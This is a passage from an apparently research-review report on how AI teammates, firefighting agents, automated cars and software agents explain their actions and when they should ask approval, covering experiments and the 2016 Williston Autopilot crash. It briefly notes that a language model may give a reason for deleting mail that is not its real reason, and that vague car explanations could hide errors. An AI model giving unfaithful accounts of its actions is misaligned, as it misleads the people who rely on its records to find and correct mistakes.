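In the reported statistics, explaining the commands lowered both trust (F(1, 42) = 4.42, η² = 0.10) and perceived competence (F(1, 42) = 5.73, η² = 0.12). Autonomy had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.59) or perceived competence (p = 0.23). The effect of explanation did not depend significantly on whether the teammate asked permission (interaction p = 0.45 for trust and p = 0.67 for competence). The competence result for autonomy contradicts a sentence in the paper that describes the more autonomous teammate as significantly more competent.

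Neither change significantly affected how aware participants felt of the teammate's actions or how well they thought they understood those actions. Only 14% of participants, about six people, asked for further explanation.

Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the constant messages distracted people from their own work and made the teammate seem less independent, as if it were seeking more human input. This is plausible, but the drop in trust is small. The trust rating averages three statements, so a fall of 0.19 is about half a step on one of them. One of the three was "I did not feel the need to monitor the autonomous agent's actions". A teammate that opens a window full of commands draws people's attention, so they may have agreed less with this statement without trusting the teammate any less.

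Explanations also had little chance to be useful in this experiment. The task was easy and most participants knew the field, so they were somewhat like the experienced Minecraft players whom explanations slowed down. As in that game, nothing went wrong that an explanation could have exposed. The study also reports no measure of how well participants performed.

The effect of an explanation can depend on what the machine has done. In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) asked people online to judge scenarios in which an AI teammate explained its actions. Explanations raised trust when the AI had disobeyed an order but lowered it when the AI had lied. The AI teammate in the network task neither disobeyed an order nor lied.

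Besides giving reasons, the full version sent more messages than the brief one and showed an extra window, all while the participant was moving cables. The lower ratings could therefore be a reaction to the interruptions rather than the reasons. A version that saved its explanations until the end of the exercise would have helped to separate the two effects.

The finding on autonomy is weaker still. It comes from comparing separate groups of people, with only about 22 in each if the groups were equal, so the study could easily have missed any effect that wasn't large. Participants also had no reason to refuse permission, so being asked gave them little real control.

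### Which way did the scale run?

The averages are puzzling because they lie near the bottom of a scale on which 5 is strong agreement, although the teammate did its job. The competence rating averages agreement with three statements: that the agent was competent at its role, capable of completing its tasks, and capable of joint problem solving. A scripted teammate might deserve a low rating on the last. But even if everyone gave the full-explanation teammate a 1 for problem solving, the other two ratings would average only about 2, which would mean people were disagreeing that it could do tasks they had just watched it do.

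One possible reason is that the answers were numbered in reverse, with 1 for "strongly agree". This can happen when survey software numbers the options in the order they appear on the form. Each score x would then correspond to 6 − x on the published scale. Trust would be 4.23 with the full explanation and 4.04 with brief reports, and competence would be 4.33 and 4.16. The p-values would stay the same, but fuller explanations would have slightly raised trust and perceived competence instead of lowering them, so there would be no drop for the distraction theory to explain.

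Nothing in the paper shows that this happened. It states the direction of the scale for every measure, and there seems to be no published correction or comment on the point. Some participants later complained about agents that explain too much, which fits the published direction. But one group wanted extra explanation when an agent is new to a team, as it was in the experiment, which fits the reverse. Only the original survey form or data could settle the question.

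Until someone checks which way the scale runs, the result is poor evidence that explanations reduce trust. Reversing the scores wouldn't change the finding that matters most for delegation, which is that there was no significant effect of autonomy and no interaction between autonomy and explanation.

### What twelve participants wanted to know

Hauptman's team then invited participants to design a better teammate. Twelve took part, five in one online session and seven in another. Everyone in the group of five worked in cyber security, networking or software. The group of seven included two graduate students, a retired electrical engineer and people who worked in insurance sales and copyright design.

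Participants imagined working on a university's IT help team with an AI that changes the settings of devices on the campus network. The AI would act almost entirely alone when an incident began, then have less freedom once the team moved on to containing the problem. This scenario came from the group's earlier study, *Adapt and Overcome* (2022), in which 103 people judged written situations. That study concluded that an agent's autonomy could change with the phase of the work, depending on how predictable and formal the tasks are.

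From the discussions, the researchers drew four things that determine a team's "need to know":

1. **The agent's confidence.** Participants wanted a visible indicator of how sure the AI was. One suggested a threshold above which it could act and simply report the outcome. If its confidence dropped in an unfamiliar situation, people would know to step in.
2. **How complex the task is for this person.** A newcomer needs more explained than an experienced colleague, and repeating an explanation soon becomes annoying. Words can also cause trouble. To a computer scientist, a "computer security survey" is an inspection, but a psychologist may expect a questionnaire.
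3. **Risk.** The more harm an action could do, the more explanation people wanted first, as they would from a human colleague.
4. **The ability to audit.** People wanted to be able to go back and find out what the AI had done and why, since a human would have to answer for its mistakes.

In the mailbox example, an agent can silently delete an advertisement from a shop it has dealt with a hundred times. If it is about to delete a message from an unknown law firm, it is probably less confident, the owner may not understand the contents, and the loss could be serious, so the first three factors all favour stopping to explain. The fourth applies to both messages, because the owner may later discover that the advertisement contained a gift voucher.

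However, these factors sometimes conflict. An agent can be highly confident about a dangerous mistake, and if it explains itself only when its confidence is low, the owner will get no explanation. A confidence indicator is useful only if the agent is right about as often as the indicator suggests, and a layperson can't check that by looking at the indicator.

Hauptman's team recommends combining complexity and risk in a table fixed in advance. The AI would read each request for help, look up its complexity and risk in the table, and explain itself accordingly. An icon beside the AI's name would show colleagues how much explanation to expect. This is workable on a campus network, where specialists can rate the risks beforehand. A mailbox owner could probably manage a simpler version, such as a list of senders whose messages always count as high risk.

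These wishes come from 12 people, mostly with technical jobs, after one easy exercise. They are a good source of ideas about what to explain, but nobody tested whether an agent designed around them would help anyone catch a mistake.

### Fewer interruptions, fuller records

Hauptman and colleagues conclude that the level of autonomy does not itself change how much explanation people need. Yet their participants broadly agreed that an AI should provide more written explanation as it becomes more autonomous. Similarly, the researchers' second recommendation is to give an agent more autonomy only when it can leave written explanations that people can consult later.

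Separating messages sent during the work from a record of it resolves much of this conflict. A message takes attention when it arrives, while a record takes none until somebody opens it, so people can sensibly want fewer messages and a fuller record from the same agent. The experiment tested only messages and found no sign that the need for them depends on autonomy, though with 44 participants this is weak evidence that no such link exists. The results don't apply to records, which nobody needed because each exercise ended without trouble.

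The need for records should grow with an agent's autonomy. A person whose agent asks before each step can ask questions or take notes along the way, but if the agent acts alone, the record may be all that is left. Hauptman and colleagues give the example of an agent on a machine cut off from the network, whose explanations exist only in a temporary chat. They would give this agent less autonomy because its reasons will be lost unless a colleague happens to write them down.

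Participants wanted the record kept where the team already documents its work, such as the ticketing system for IT problems. One participant without a technical job, who worked in insurance sales, pointed out that this makes it much easier to reconstruct what happened. The command window in the experiment showed exactly what the teammate had typed, but a layperson would need to know the commands to follow it.

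For a mailbox, a useful entry might read: "Deleted 312 newsletters you had not opened for a year. You can restore them until 4 March." It gives the action, the reason for it and the deadline for reversing it. The software can record the action and the deadline automatically. The reason is harder to trust if a language model writes it, since it may justify the deletion without being the real reason for it. Storing the reason at the time of the deletion still helps, because an account written then can't be adjusted to fit the owner's later complaints.

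Such a log is useful only after something goes wrong, such as when an invoice is missing and the owner wants to know whether the agent is to blame, what else disappeared and which rule to change. It is a poor substitute for an approval request before an irreversible deletion, because finding the cause doesn't recover what was deleted.

In the 2021 experiment *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts felt in control of the team's moral conduct when they quickly noticed the consequences of its decisions, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences emerged much later. They were too busy to use many explanations during the task but called them useful afterwards. A record would suit such people because it keeps the explanations available until they have time for them. A household, though, usually has no manager or auditor whose job is to check the record.

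### A firefighting agent that hands decisions back

One of the experiments in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), from Delft University of Technology, was a more demanding test of autonomy and explanation together. In it, 72 people supervised simulated firefighting agents. They were not firefighters, but they completed a tutorial first. They came from the university and the researchers' personal contacts, and all but four were known to be between 18 and 34.

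The agent searched a burning office building for victims and sometimes reached a morally difficult choice, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue someone. It estimated how sensitive the choice was on a scale from 0 to 6, then either decided alone or passed the choice to the participant. For a rescue, the estimate was

M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D,

where R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise they are 0. The numbers came from a survey in which 54 people rated such situations.

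Every participant worked with two agents. The less autonomous agent handed over any choice that scored above 3.5, and the more autonomous one handed over only those above 5.0. Suppose the building has 40 minutes left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. The score is then M = 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47, so the less autonomous agent asks the participant to decide and the more autonomous one makes the decision itself. Participants could always take a decision back from the agent or return it.

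| Average result | Less autonomous agent | More autonomous agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the person | 70.6% | 18.6% | not reported |
| Trust in its ability, 0 to 7 | 5.92 | 5.65 | 0.34 |
| Trust in its morals, 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 | < 0.005 |
| Meaningful human control | 50.6% | 46.9% | < 0.05 |

Unlike the ratings in the network task, these are near the top of the scale, as one would expect for agents that worked. Greater autonomy reduced trust in the agent's morals but not measurably in its ability. An experiment that measures only overall trust could miss this difference.

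"Meaningful human control" here means that people understand what the agent does, can influence it and accept responsibility for the outcome. Verhagen measured five parts of this and used the lowest score as the overall score, so a person who felt fully responsible but didn't understand the agent received a low score. Understanding the agent was the most common weak point, in about 39% of cases.

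The two agents behaved very differently, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed. Of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement to higher autonomy. The trust ratings support this, but fewer than a third of the participants stated that preference. Almost half didn't notice which agent was making most of the moral decisions, which is at least as important. A product should notify users directly when it changes its level of autonomy, since they may not work it out from its behaviour.

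### Explaining what could happen

Participants also received one of three explanations. All three gave the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide. One included nothing else, another added how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the score, and the last added the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

None of these differences had a significant effect on trust, and explanation and autonomy did not interact (p = 0.98 for trust in ability, p = 0.92 for trust in morals). But participants who saw the consequences let fewer of the agent's allocations stand than those who saw the feature contributions or no extra information (p < 0.05 for each comparison), mostly because they took back more decisions for themselves.

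With the more autonomous agent, people who saw the consequences took back a larger share of decisions once the sensitivity score passed about 4.1. The share stayed flat with the other two explanations. The less autonomous agent had already handed decisions that serious to people, so they had none to take back. This suggests that explaining consequences matters most when an agent makes serious decisions itself, although the test for an interaction between autonomy and explanation on overrides was not significant (p = 0.22).

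These results fit the idea of risk as a determinant better than Hauptman's ratings do. The list of features explained how the agent had calculated a number, but participants didn't need to know anything about that calculation to judge what was at stake when they were shown the consequences. For the same reason, a mail agent might do better to write "If this is your only copy of the lease, you may be unable to recover it" than to list the features that led it to choose "delete".

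But more intervention is not necessarily better. Verhagen counted a decision as one a human should take if it scored above 4.2, the point at which people in the survey became uncomfortable with leaving it to a machine. That threshold is based on comfort, not on whether humans decide better. The researchers also wrote the consequences by hand, whereas an agent would have to predict them correctly. Even with this threshold, participants using the more autonomous agent intervened in only about 27% of the decisions above it.

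Two other Delft experiments show why it is risky to generalise from the network task. In the first, 72 people worked on a simulated search and rescue with an agent that stayed silent, disclosed information, disclosed and explained it, or adapted its communication. Disclosure and explanation raised trust and understanding, with no evidence of extra workload. In the second, 80 people worked with an agent that broke their trust partway through. Trust returned to its earlier level except in teams whose members carried out some actions jointly with the agent. In those teams, trust seemed to match the agent's actual reliability more closely. People may learn things about a machine by working alongside it that they would not learn from its messages.

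### A robot that suggests where to go

Verhagen also built a system for a physical robot meant to search smoke-filled buildings. Firefighters often steer such robots by remote control, using a camera that shows very little. The system proposes three destinations, uses a map and a chart to show why it rates them highly, and drives the robot to the one the operator picks. The operator still marks doors, victims and obstacles.

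Four laypeople used both a joystick and the new system to control a small robot in a mock building made of moving boxes. The researchers blurred the camera image to imitate smoke. With the joystick, the participants had a median of 3 crashes, explored 87.5% of the rooms and found 75% of the victims. With the new system, they had a median of 0.5 crashes but explored only 37.5% of the rooms and found 33% of the victims. They still valued the new system's suggestions and automatic driving, and found the joystick frustrating.

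Another 26 laypeople, who only watched screen recordings, came to the opposite view. They preferred the joystick and rated the new system as more work (49.6 against 38.6 out of 100) and less usable (47.0 against 64.6). An experienced firefighting-robot operator who watched the same recordings agreed with the four who had driven the robot, but wanted the option of full manual control at times.

Verhagen concludes that laypeople's ratings of videos are a poor guide to working with a robot. The viewers saw how crowded the new screen was without experiencing how hard the joystick was to control. The in-person group was very small, but the warning is reasonable, and it applies to any study in which people judge an agent they have never used, including Zhang's online scenarios.

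The comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because the joystick robot made no suggestions to explain. Two of the four people who used the new system said they had hardly looked at the chart of reasons. They were choosing among three nearby points, and a poor choice usually meant only a short drive.

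## Automated cars, from supervising driver to passenger

A person in an automated car may have to watch the road the whole time, may have to stay ready to take over when the car alerts them, or may only be a passenger. The steering wheel can turn by itself in all three cases, so a non-expert first needs to know which role they have.

The usual scale of driving automation comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International. *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains the scale in plain language.

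| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives and watches |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and watches |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives and watches |
| 3 | Does all the driving until it can't continue | Stays available to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited area | Rides |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Rides |

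The SAE levels mostly describe how responsibility is divided between the driver and the system, rather than how well the car drives. A Level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to notice every hazard. The car may also have automatic emergency braking, but only as a backup for the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the SAE standard makes avoiding crashes part of the system's job.

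NHTSA tells car buyers on its website that every vehicle for sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention at all times. That may be slightly too broad, since the same page describes Level 3 as "not widely available" rather than unavailable. The regulator also avoids the term "self-driving" because it too often gives people the wrong idea of what drivers have to do today.

### Thirty-seven minutes on Autopilot

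On 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling between jobs in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Despite the name, Autopilot was a Level 2 system that kept the car in its lane at a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead. Near Williston, Florida, an oncoming truck turned left across the road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which tore off the roof and killed the driver.

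The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and is independent of the regulator. Its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's own data. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In those 37 minutes, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time.

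The dashboard displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times the car went on to sound a chime. It never reached the second, louder chime, so the driver must have touched the wheel in time after each warning. That stopped the warnings, and the system had no other way to measure whether he was paying attention. The NTSB considers wheel contact a poor measure of attention, because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where a person is looking.

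Investigators calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The Tesla driver had last touched the controls 1 minute and 51 seconds before the crash, to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph. He neither braked nor steered before the impact, and investigators could not establish what he was doing instead.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways the manufacturer had warned against.

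### What an explanation could have changed

The car couldn't have given the driver a message about the truck, because its software never identified it. It didn't brake or sound a collision warning, and a description of its current actions would have been something like "keeping lane, 74 mph", which was accurate but useless. When NHTSA asked other companies, none said that their automatic brakes of that period were designed for traffic crossing the car's path, so the problem wasn't unique to this car.

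The driver could have been told, as a general fact about the system, that it might not react to a vehicle crossing in front of him. If a sentence saying this had appeared on the screen when he switched Autopilot on, he would have known to watch every junction. The owner's manual did warn that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic joins and leaves by ramps, and that drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. But these were among 16 warnings and four cautions in ten pages. The passages the NTSB quotes also give the rule about roads without mentioning that the car might not react to a crossing truck.

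Board member Christopher Hart added a statement about how real drivers behave. The road at Williston was arguably a "highway", so even a careful reader could have misunderstood the rule. Very few owners read the manual, Hart wrote, and those who do may forget it, or experiment to see how far they can push the car. Hart also criticised the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know they still have a crucial role when the autopilot is flying, but the public may conclude from the name that the system does everything.

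The NTSB concluded that the driver either did not know the guidance or did not follow it, but couldn't tell which. Better information would have helped only in the first case. The experiments on lost awareness also show why knowing the guidance doesn't make a person good at watching an uneventful road for 37 minutes.

A driver who knows the rule but still stops paying attention needs attention monitoring. Above 45 mph, the Williston car waited one to five minutes before its first warning, depending on conditions. At lower speeds it generally gave none. A European rule then about to take effect required lane-keeping systems to warn drivers after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and to switch off in a controlled way after a minute. The NTSB asked manufacturers to find better ways to sense attention, and described a Cadillac system that uses a small camera to track the driver's head position.

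Tesla changed its software four months after the crash. The new version shortened some of the intervals and, after three warnings, disabled automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Under that rule, the man at Williston would presumably have lost automatic steering before the end of his trip. But the car still monitored attention through the steering wheel, so a driver could avoid the warnings while looking at something else.

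The remaining safeguard, a limit on where the system works, doesn't depend on the driver's knowledge or attention. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for, which can include the type of road, the speed, the weather and the light. Autopilot already used map data to distinguish between roads. On the undivided road where the trip began, it held the car to 5 mph above the speed limit. It classed the divided road where the crash happened as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph there. It worked on both, although neither was a limited-access road. If Autopilot had been unavailable on those roads, the driver would have been steering for himself when he reached the junction.

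The NTSB recommended such limits to all manufacturers of Level 2 systems. NHTSA, the regulator, was less critical and closed its own investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect, because the systems had performed as designed. Both conclusions can be right, since a system can work as designed while the design requires more attention than people will give. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, in which another driver died when a car with Autopilot engaged hit a semitrailer.

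### Before the car acts, or after?

A car that does detect a hazard can give its reasons, and then the timing matters. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, compared four possibilities in a driving simulator:

- **No explanation.** The car acted without a word.
- **Before.** Seven seconds ahead, a voice gave the reason and the action: "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
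- **After.** The voice spoke within a second of the action: "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- **Permission.** The car gave its reason, then asked the person to approve or refuse, as in "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?"

The 32 participants had an average age of about 27, and none were professional drivers. The researchers checked their licence status first and paid them $20 each. Everyone sat in a real car surrounded by screens, practised for about three minutes, and then took four drives of six to eight minutes, one of each kind. The simulated car worked at Level 4, so participants didn't have to watch the road and couldn't take the wheel. On each drive it did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as pulling over for a police car or changing its route.

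Participants trusted the car most when it explained its actions beforehand. Their trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were significantly higher than when the car gave no explanation (p = 0.013), explained afterwards (p = 0.018) or asked for permission (p = 0.04). They also liked the car more when it explained beforehand than when it gave no explanation (p = 0.013) or asked for permission (p = 0.031). Anxiety (p = 0.67) and workload (p = 0.09) did not differ significantly among the four conditions.

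Trust averaged across the "before" and "after" drives was not significantly higher than in drives without explanations (F(1, 31) = 0.51, p = 0.48). Du and colleagues think timing may explain the mixed results of earlier studies, since the three that found benefits gave explanations before the car acted, and the one that found no gain in trust gave them afterwards.

Asking permission gave participants more control, but it did not raise their trust ratings. They considered the car that asked less intelligent than the car that announced its plans (p = 0.041). This is understandable when the car asks whether to pull over for a police car with its siren on, since a competent driver should know the answer. But when participants ranked the four drives at the end by how much they had trusted the car, they ranked asking permission about as high as explaining in advance (p = 0.31), and both above the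 other two. The rating questionnaire covered qualities such as competence and predictability, and people may have been judging something else when they ranked the drives.

The design leaves some doubt about why the advance explanation did well. The four kinds of drive contained different events, and only the "after" drive had a truck stopping abruptly ahead, which could have lowered trust whatever the voice said. The "before" condition also gave participants both a reason and seven seconds' notice, so hearing "Slowing down" seven seconds early, without a reason, might have worked just as well. The car never made a mistake, so higher trust here doesn't mean better-calibrated trust.

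### When the car wants to hand over

At Level 3, people can stop watching the road but have to take over when the car alerts them. How long that takes is uncertain. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NHTSA Releases Final Findings on Fatal Tesla Collision*, Consumer Reports cited research in which drivers needed three to 17 seconds to regain control after an alert. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 feet in three seconds and about 1,600 feet in 17.

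If a Level 3 car had been travelling on the Williston road at the same speed, had spotted the truck at the earliest possible moment and had immediately asked its driver to take over, the driver would have had 10.4 seconds. That is enough time for the quickest people in that range but not for the slowest. Takeover requests are therefore better suited to things a car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, than to sudden obstacles, for which the car has to brake by itself.

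The wording of a warning also affects how people drive. Du's team describes *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which a partly automated car spoke before it acted. Some drivers heard only what the car was doing, others only why, and others both. Those who heard both drove most safely, and those who heard only what the car was doing drove least safely. Those who heard only why felt most positive about the car, so, as with the decision trees in Minecraft, the message people liked most was not the one that helped them most.

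The result also makes sense for a full takeover, though this experiment did not test one. A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead, braking" knows where to look and what the car is already doing, while "braking" alone leaves out where the danger is. For a handover, the equivalent might be "Roadworks ahead, take the wheel." A longer message would take up seconds that the driver needs for looking at the road.

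The car can give the rest of the explanation later. In a 2018 study by Körber and colleagues, drivers were told the reason for a takeover request only afterwards. They did not trust the car significantly more, but they felt that they understood the system and its requests better. That could help them next time if they learn something general, such as that the car can't follow temporary lane markings.

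A car can also help drivers anticipate a handover by showing how uncertain it is. Du's team cites two experiments, by Beller and colleagues and by Helldin and colleagues, in which this improved drivers' awareness of the situation and their knowledge of the car's limits. But it works only when the car can detect that it is having difficulty, and the Williston car had not detected the truck.

Practice also helps. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviews research on what people in and around automated cars need to know. In one study it cites, drivers who had trained with an automated system reacted faster than untrained drivers in emergencies that required them to take over, and their trust better matched what the system could do. In another, drivers quickly adjusted their trust once they had clearly seen a car's limits. A buyer might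 therefore learn more from rehearsing one handover on a quiet street than from reading the manual.

Some drivers won't respond because they are asleep or ill. The Williston car would then have slowed to a stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Hart found this "very troubling" because other vehicles could crash into a stationary car on a fast road, but wasn't sure whether it was worse than a car carrying on at speed with nobody in control. A system that relies on the driver to take over needs a safe response for when the driver doesn't, and the people in the car need to know what that response will be.

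### What passengers want explained

Passengers in a Level 4 car can't prevent a crash, so an explanation has to be useful for some other reason. In a survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 participants felt uneasy when they couldn't understand an automated vehicle's behaviour, particularly when it did something unexpected, and 27 believed they would trust it much more if it could explain its actions.

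People's expectations are weak evidence of what they would actually feel. When Du's participants heard real explanations, those given after the event did not raise their trust, and even those given beforehand did not measurably reduce their anxiety. But the survey does suggest that explanations matter most when the car acts unexpectedly, and other research supports this. In a 2020 study by Shen and colleagues, cited in Tekkesinoglu's review, people mostly agreed that near-crashes and emergencies call for an explanation and saw less need for one in ordinary driving.

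Suppose a woman is reading on her way to the airport when the car brakes hard. She wants to know whether she is in danger and whether the car has detected the hazard. If the car had announced every lane change and traffic light for the past 20 minutes, she would probably have learned to ignore its voice. The message "Cyclist pulled out, braking" is useful to her mainly because the car has been quiet until then.

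A passenger's questions may be hard to predict. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei (2025) first collected questions that potential passengers might ask. Existing explanations don't readily answer many of them, because they are mostly designed to help engineers debug their systems. In a second study, participants who could read interactive text explanations understood the car's decisions better than those who only watched what it did. Comparing the interactive explanations with a fixed message would have been more informative, since almost any information might do better than none.

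Passengers often want to know why the car did not do something. If it waits behind a parked van for two minutes, "waiting for obstruction" tells a passenger nothing new. She wants to know why it didn't go round. Tekkesinoglu's review cites a study by Omeiza and colleagues in which answers to "why not" questions improved people's understanding the most. An answer such as "the other lane isn't clear for long enough" also lets her compare the reason with what she can see through the window.

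The best way to give a passenger an explanation depends on what else she is doing. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an agent in a car should speak, cites evidence that people receive spoken and visual explanations differently when they are busy with something other than driving. It also lists perceived risk, driving difficulty and culture among the influences on how people judge an explanation. No single setting will suit someone reading, a nervous first-time rider and a group of friends talking.

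Kim, Yeo and colleagues, in *What and When to Explain?*, evaluated explanations on the road rather than in the laboratory. They argue that explanations make passengers less anxious by helping them feel more in control. Matching explanations to the risk in traffic seems to improve the ride without adding mental effort. This fits what people say about near-crashes, and it would spare passengers unneeded explanations on empty streets.

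The traffic risk a car calculates may still differ from what alarms a passenger. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to predict when passengers want an explanation. Passengers' body movements and physical state were among the best predictors. A car could use these signals to speak when a passenger tenses up, but it would have to monitor the passenger's body, and some people would reasonably prefer to press a button when they want an explanation.

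### Explanations from a car that gets things wrong

The explanations in Du's experiment were always correct, but real ones won't always be. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, put 232 people through simulated drives in which the car sometimes gave wrong explanations of its driving. Errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car, less satisfied with its explanations and less confident in its ability. They also rated its driving as worse, although the driving was identical. These effects were larger when the error was more severe or the situation potentially more harmful. People who already trusted automated cars, or knew more about them, generally gave higher ratings.

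When a car gives a wrong explanation, it is fairly sensible for a passenger to lose some confidence in its driving as well as in its explanations. Consider a passenger who hears "slowing for pedestrian" and sees an empty pavement. The explanation may be unfaithful, in which case the car slowed for a good reason that it didn't give. Or the car may have detected somebody who isn't there, in which case its driving is suspect too. She can't tell from the back seat which of these happened.

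*A Transparency Paradox?* (2024) looked more directly at cars that perceive their surroundings badly, varying how specific the explanations were and how often the car's perception failed. Detailed explanations combined with frequent errors generally made passengers feel less safe, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that the detail made people more aware of the system's limitations. Some participants also found the detailed explanations wordy and repetitive.

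Explanations therefore don't reliably reassure people when a car is making mistakes, and specific ones may make them feel less safe. If the car really does misread its surroundings, a passenger who feels less safe is better informed than one who feels fine. But a company that measures only comfort would have a reason to switch to vague messages such as "adjusting speed for traffic", which passengers could never show to be wrong.

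Passengers can do little even when they are right to worry about the car. A Level 2 driver who learns that the car is failing to detect things can take the wheel, while a passenger can only end the ride or decline to book another. Detailed explanations of a car's errors would be more useful to passengers who had an easy way to get out, and to someone at the company who could take the car off the road.

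### With nobody to ask

Members of the public ride in robotaxis such as Waymo's as passengers, with no driver in the front seat. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues think that the purpose of transparency changes as cars become more automated. In a partly automated car, it is needed for handing control back to the driver. At Level 5, or full automation, it may no longer be critical for safety, and mostly serves to increase trust and make the ride more comfortable.

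Riders' comfort depends on much more than the driving. The interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) covered the whole journey, from hailing the car to being dropped off. Interviewers asked riders what worried them when they ordered, which messages they paid attention to while waiting, and what they would normally contact a human driver about before pickup. They also asked separately whether riders trusted the car to drive safely and whether they trusted it to find them and choose a sensible route.

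A taxi driver explains very little about steering but answers many questions, such as "Which entrance are you at?" and "Can you wait two minutes?" A rider with a heavy suitcase may be quite confident that a robotaxi won't hit anything, but an explanation of its braking won't tell her whether it will leave without her.

At the highest levels of automation, explanations are no longer critical for safety in normal driving, but they still are when something goes wrong. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, its passengers must decide whether they would be safer inside the car or out of it. They need to know whether it will move again, whether anyone is coming and how to reach a person. Tekkesinoglu's review lists the belief that one can take control or contact a human operator among the main grounds for trusting an automated car. Passengers with no steering wheel in reach can only contact the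 operator, so that option has to work, and they have to know about it before they need it.

After a crash, people who were not in the car may need an explanation, including relatives, insurers, investigators and the other driver. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) argue that vehicles making high-stakes decisions should explain or justify them to meet transparency rules. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues consider transparency necessary for accountability, because nobody can judge an action properly without the relevant information.

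A car's spoken explanation to a passenger is poor evidence for a crash investigation because it is brief, it may not accurately describe why the car acted as it did, and the passenger may not remember it. Investigators need a record of what the car detected, what it did and who or what was in control at each moment. Such a record existed for the Williston crash, but only Tesla had the software to read it, so the NTSB depended on the company to retrieve and interpret the data. The data listed in the federal standard for crash recorders, which dated from 2006, were not enough even to show whether a person or the car's automation had been driving.

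The NTSB therefore asked the US government to define what data automated cars should record and to make that data readily available to investigators and regulators. The request did not mention passengers. Someone injured in a robotaxi may still have to ask the company operating it what happened in the last ten seconds before the crash, even if they heard a reason for every turn during the ride.

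## Everyday computer tasks handed to software agents

A software agent may write to a landlord, rename 300 photographs and book a flight in one afternoon, mostly out of its user's sight, whereas a robotaxi does one job and its passengers can at least see the road. People are handing over more of this work to agents. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, describes a shift within a year from conversations towards long tasks that an agent carries out.

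### How a request becomes an action

Suppose Rosa types, "Ask my landlord to fix the boiler, then put the visit in my calendar." The agent's language model first turns this into a plan: find the landlord's address, send a message, wait for a reply, add the date to the calendar.

A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to do everyday computer tasks. A tool is a small program with blanks to fill in. To email Rosa's landlord, for example, the model fills in an address, a subject and a message, which together make a tool call. The software around the model then runs the tool, sending an email that Rosa can't take back. It returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step.

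The agent could show her something at three points:

- **Before it starts,** it can show the plan. Rosa can check that it will write to the landlord and not hire a plumber, but the plan may not contain the address or the wording yet.
- **During the work,** it can show a tool call before running it. Rosa sees the finished email and may notice that the address belongs to her previous landlord.
- **Afterwards,** it can show what it did. Rosa can still correct the calendar, but she can only apologise for the email.

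### Twenty students and OpenClaw

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied when people want an agent to stop and ask. Twenty students at Virginia Tech gave five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can search files, browse the web, run commands and send email. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

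| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the file search, the recommendation or the submission check. They also wanted it to ask permission significantly more for the email than for any other task (p < 0.003 for each comparison).

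A mistake in the submission check could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of graded work, so the researchers rated its stakes as high and the email's as only moderate. Yet students trusted the agent with the check about as much as with planning a schedule, and their wish for approval was lower than for any other task. OpenClaw only named the file it identified as final, and the student could open that file before submitting it.

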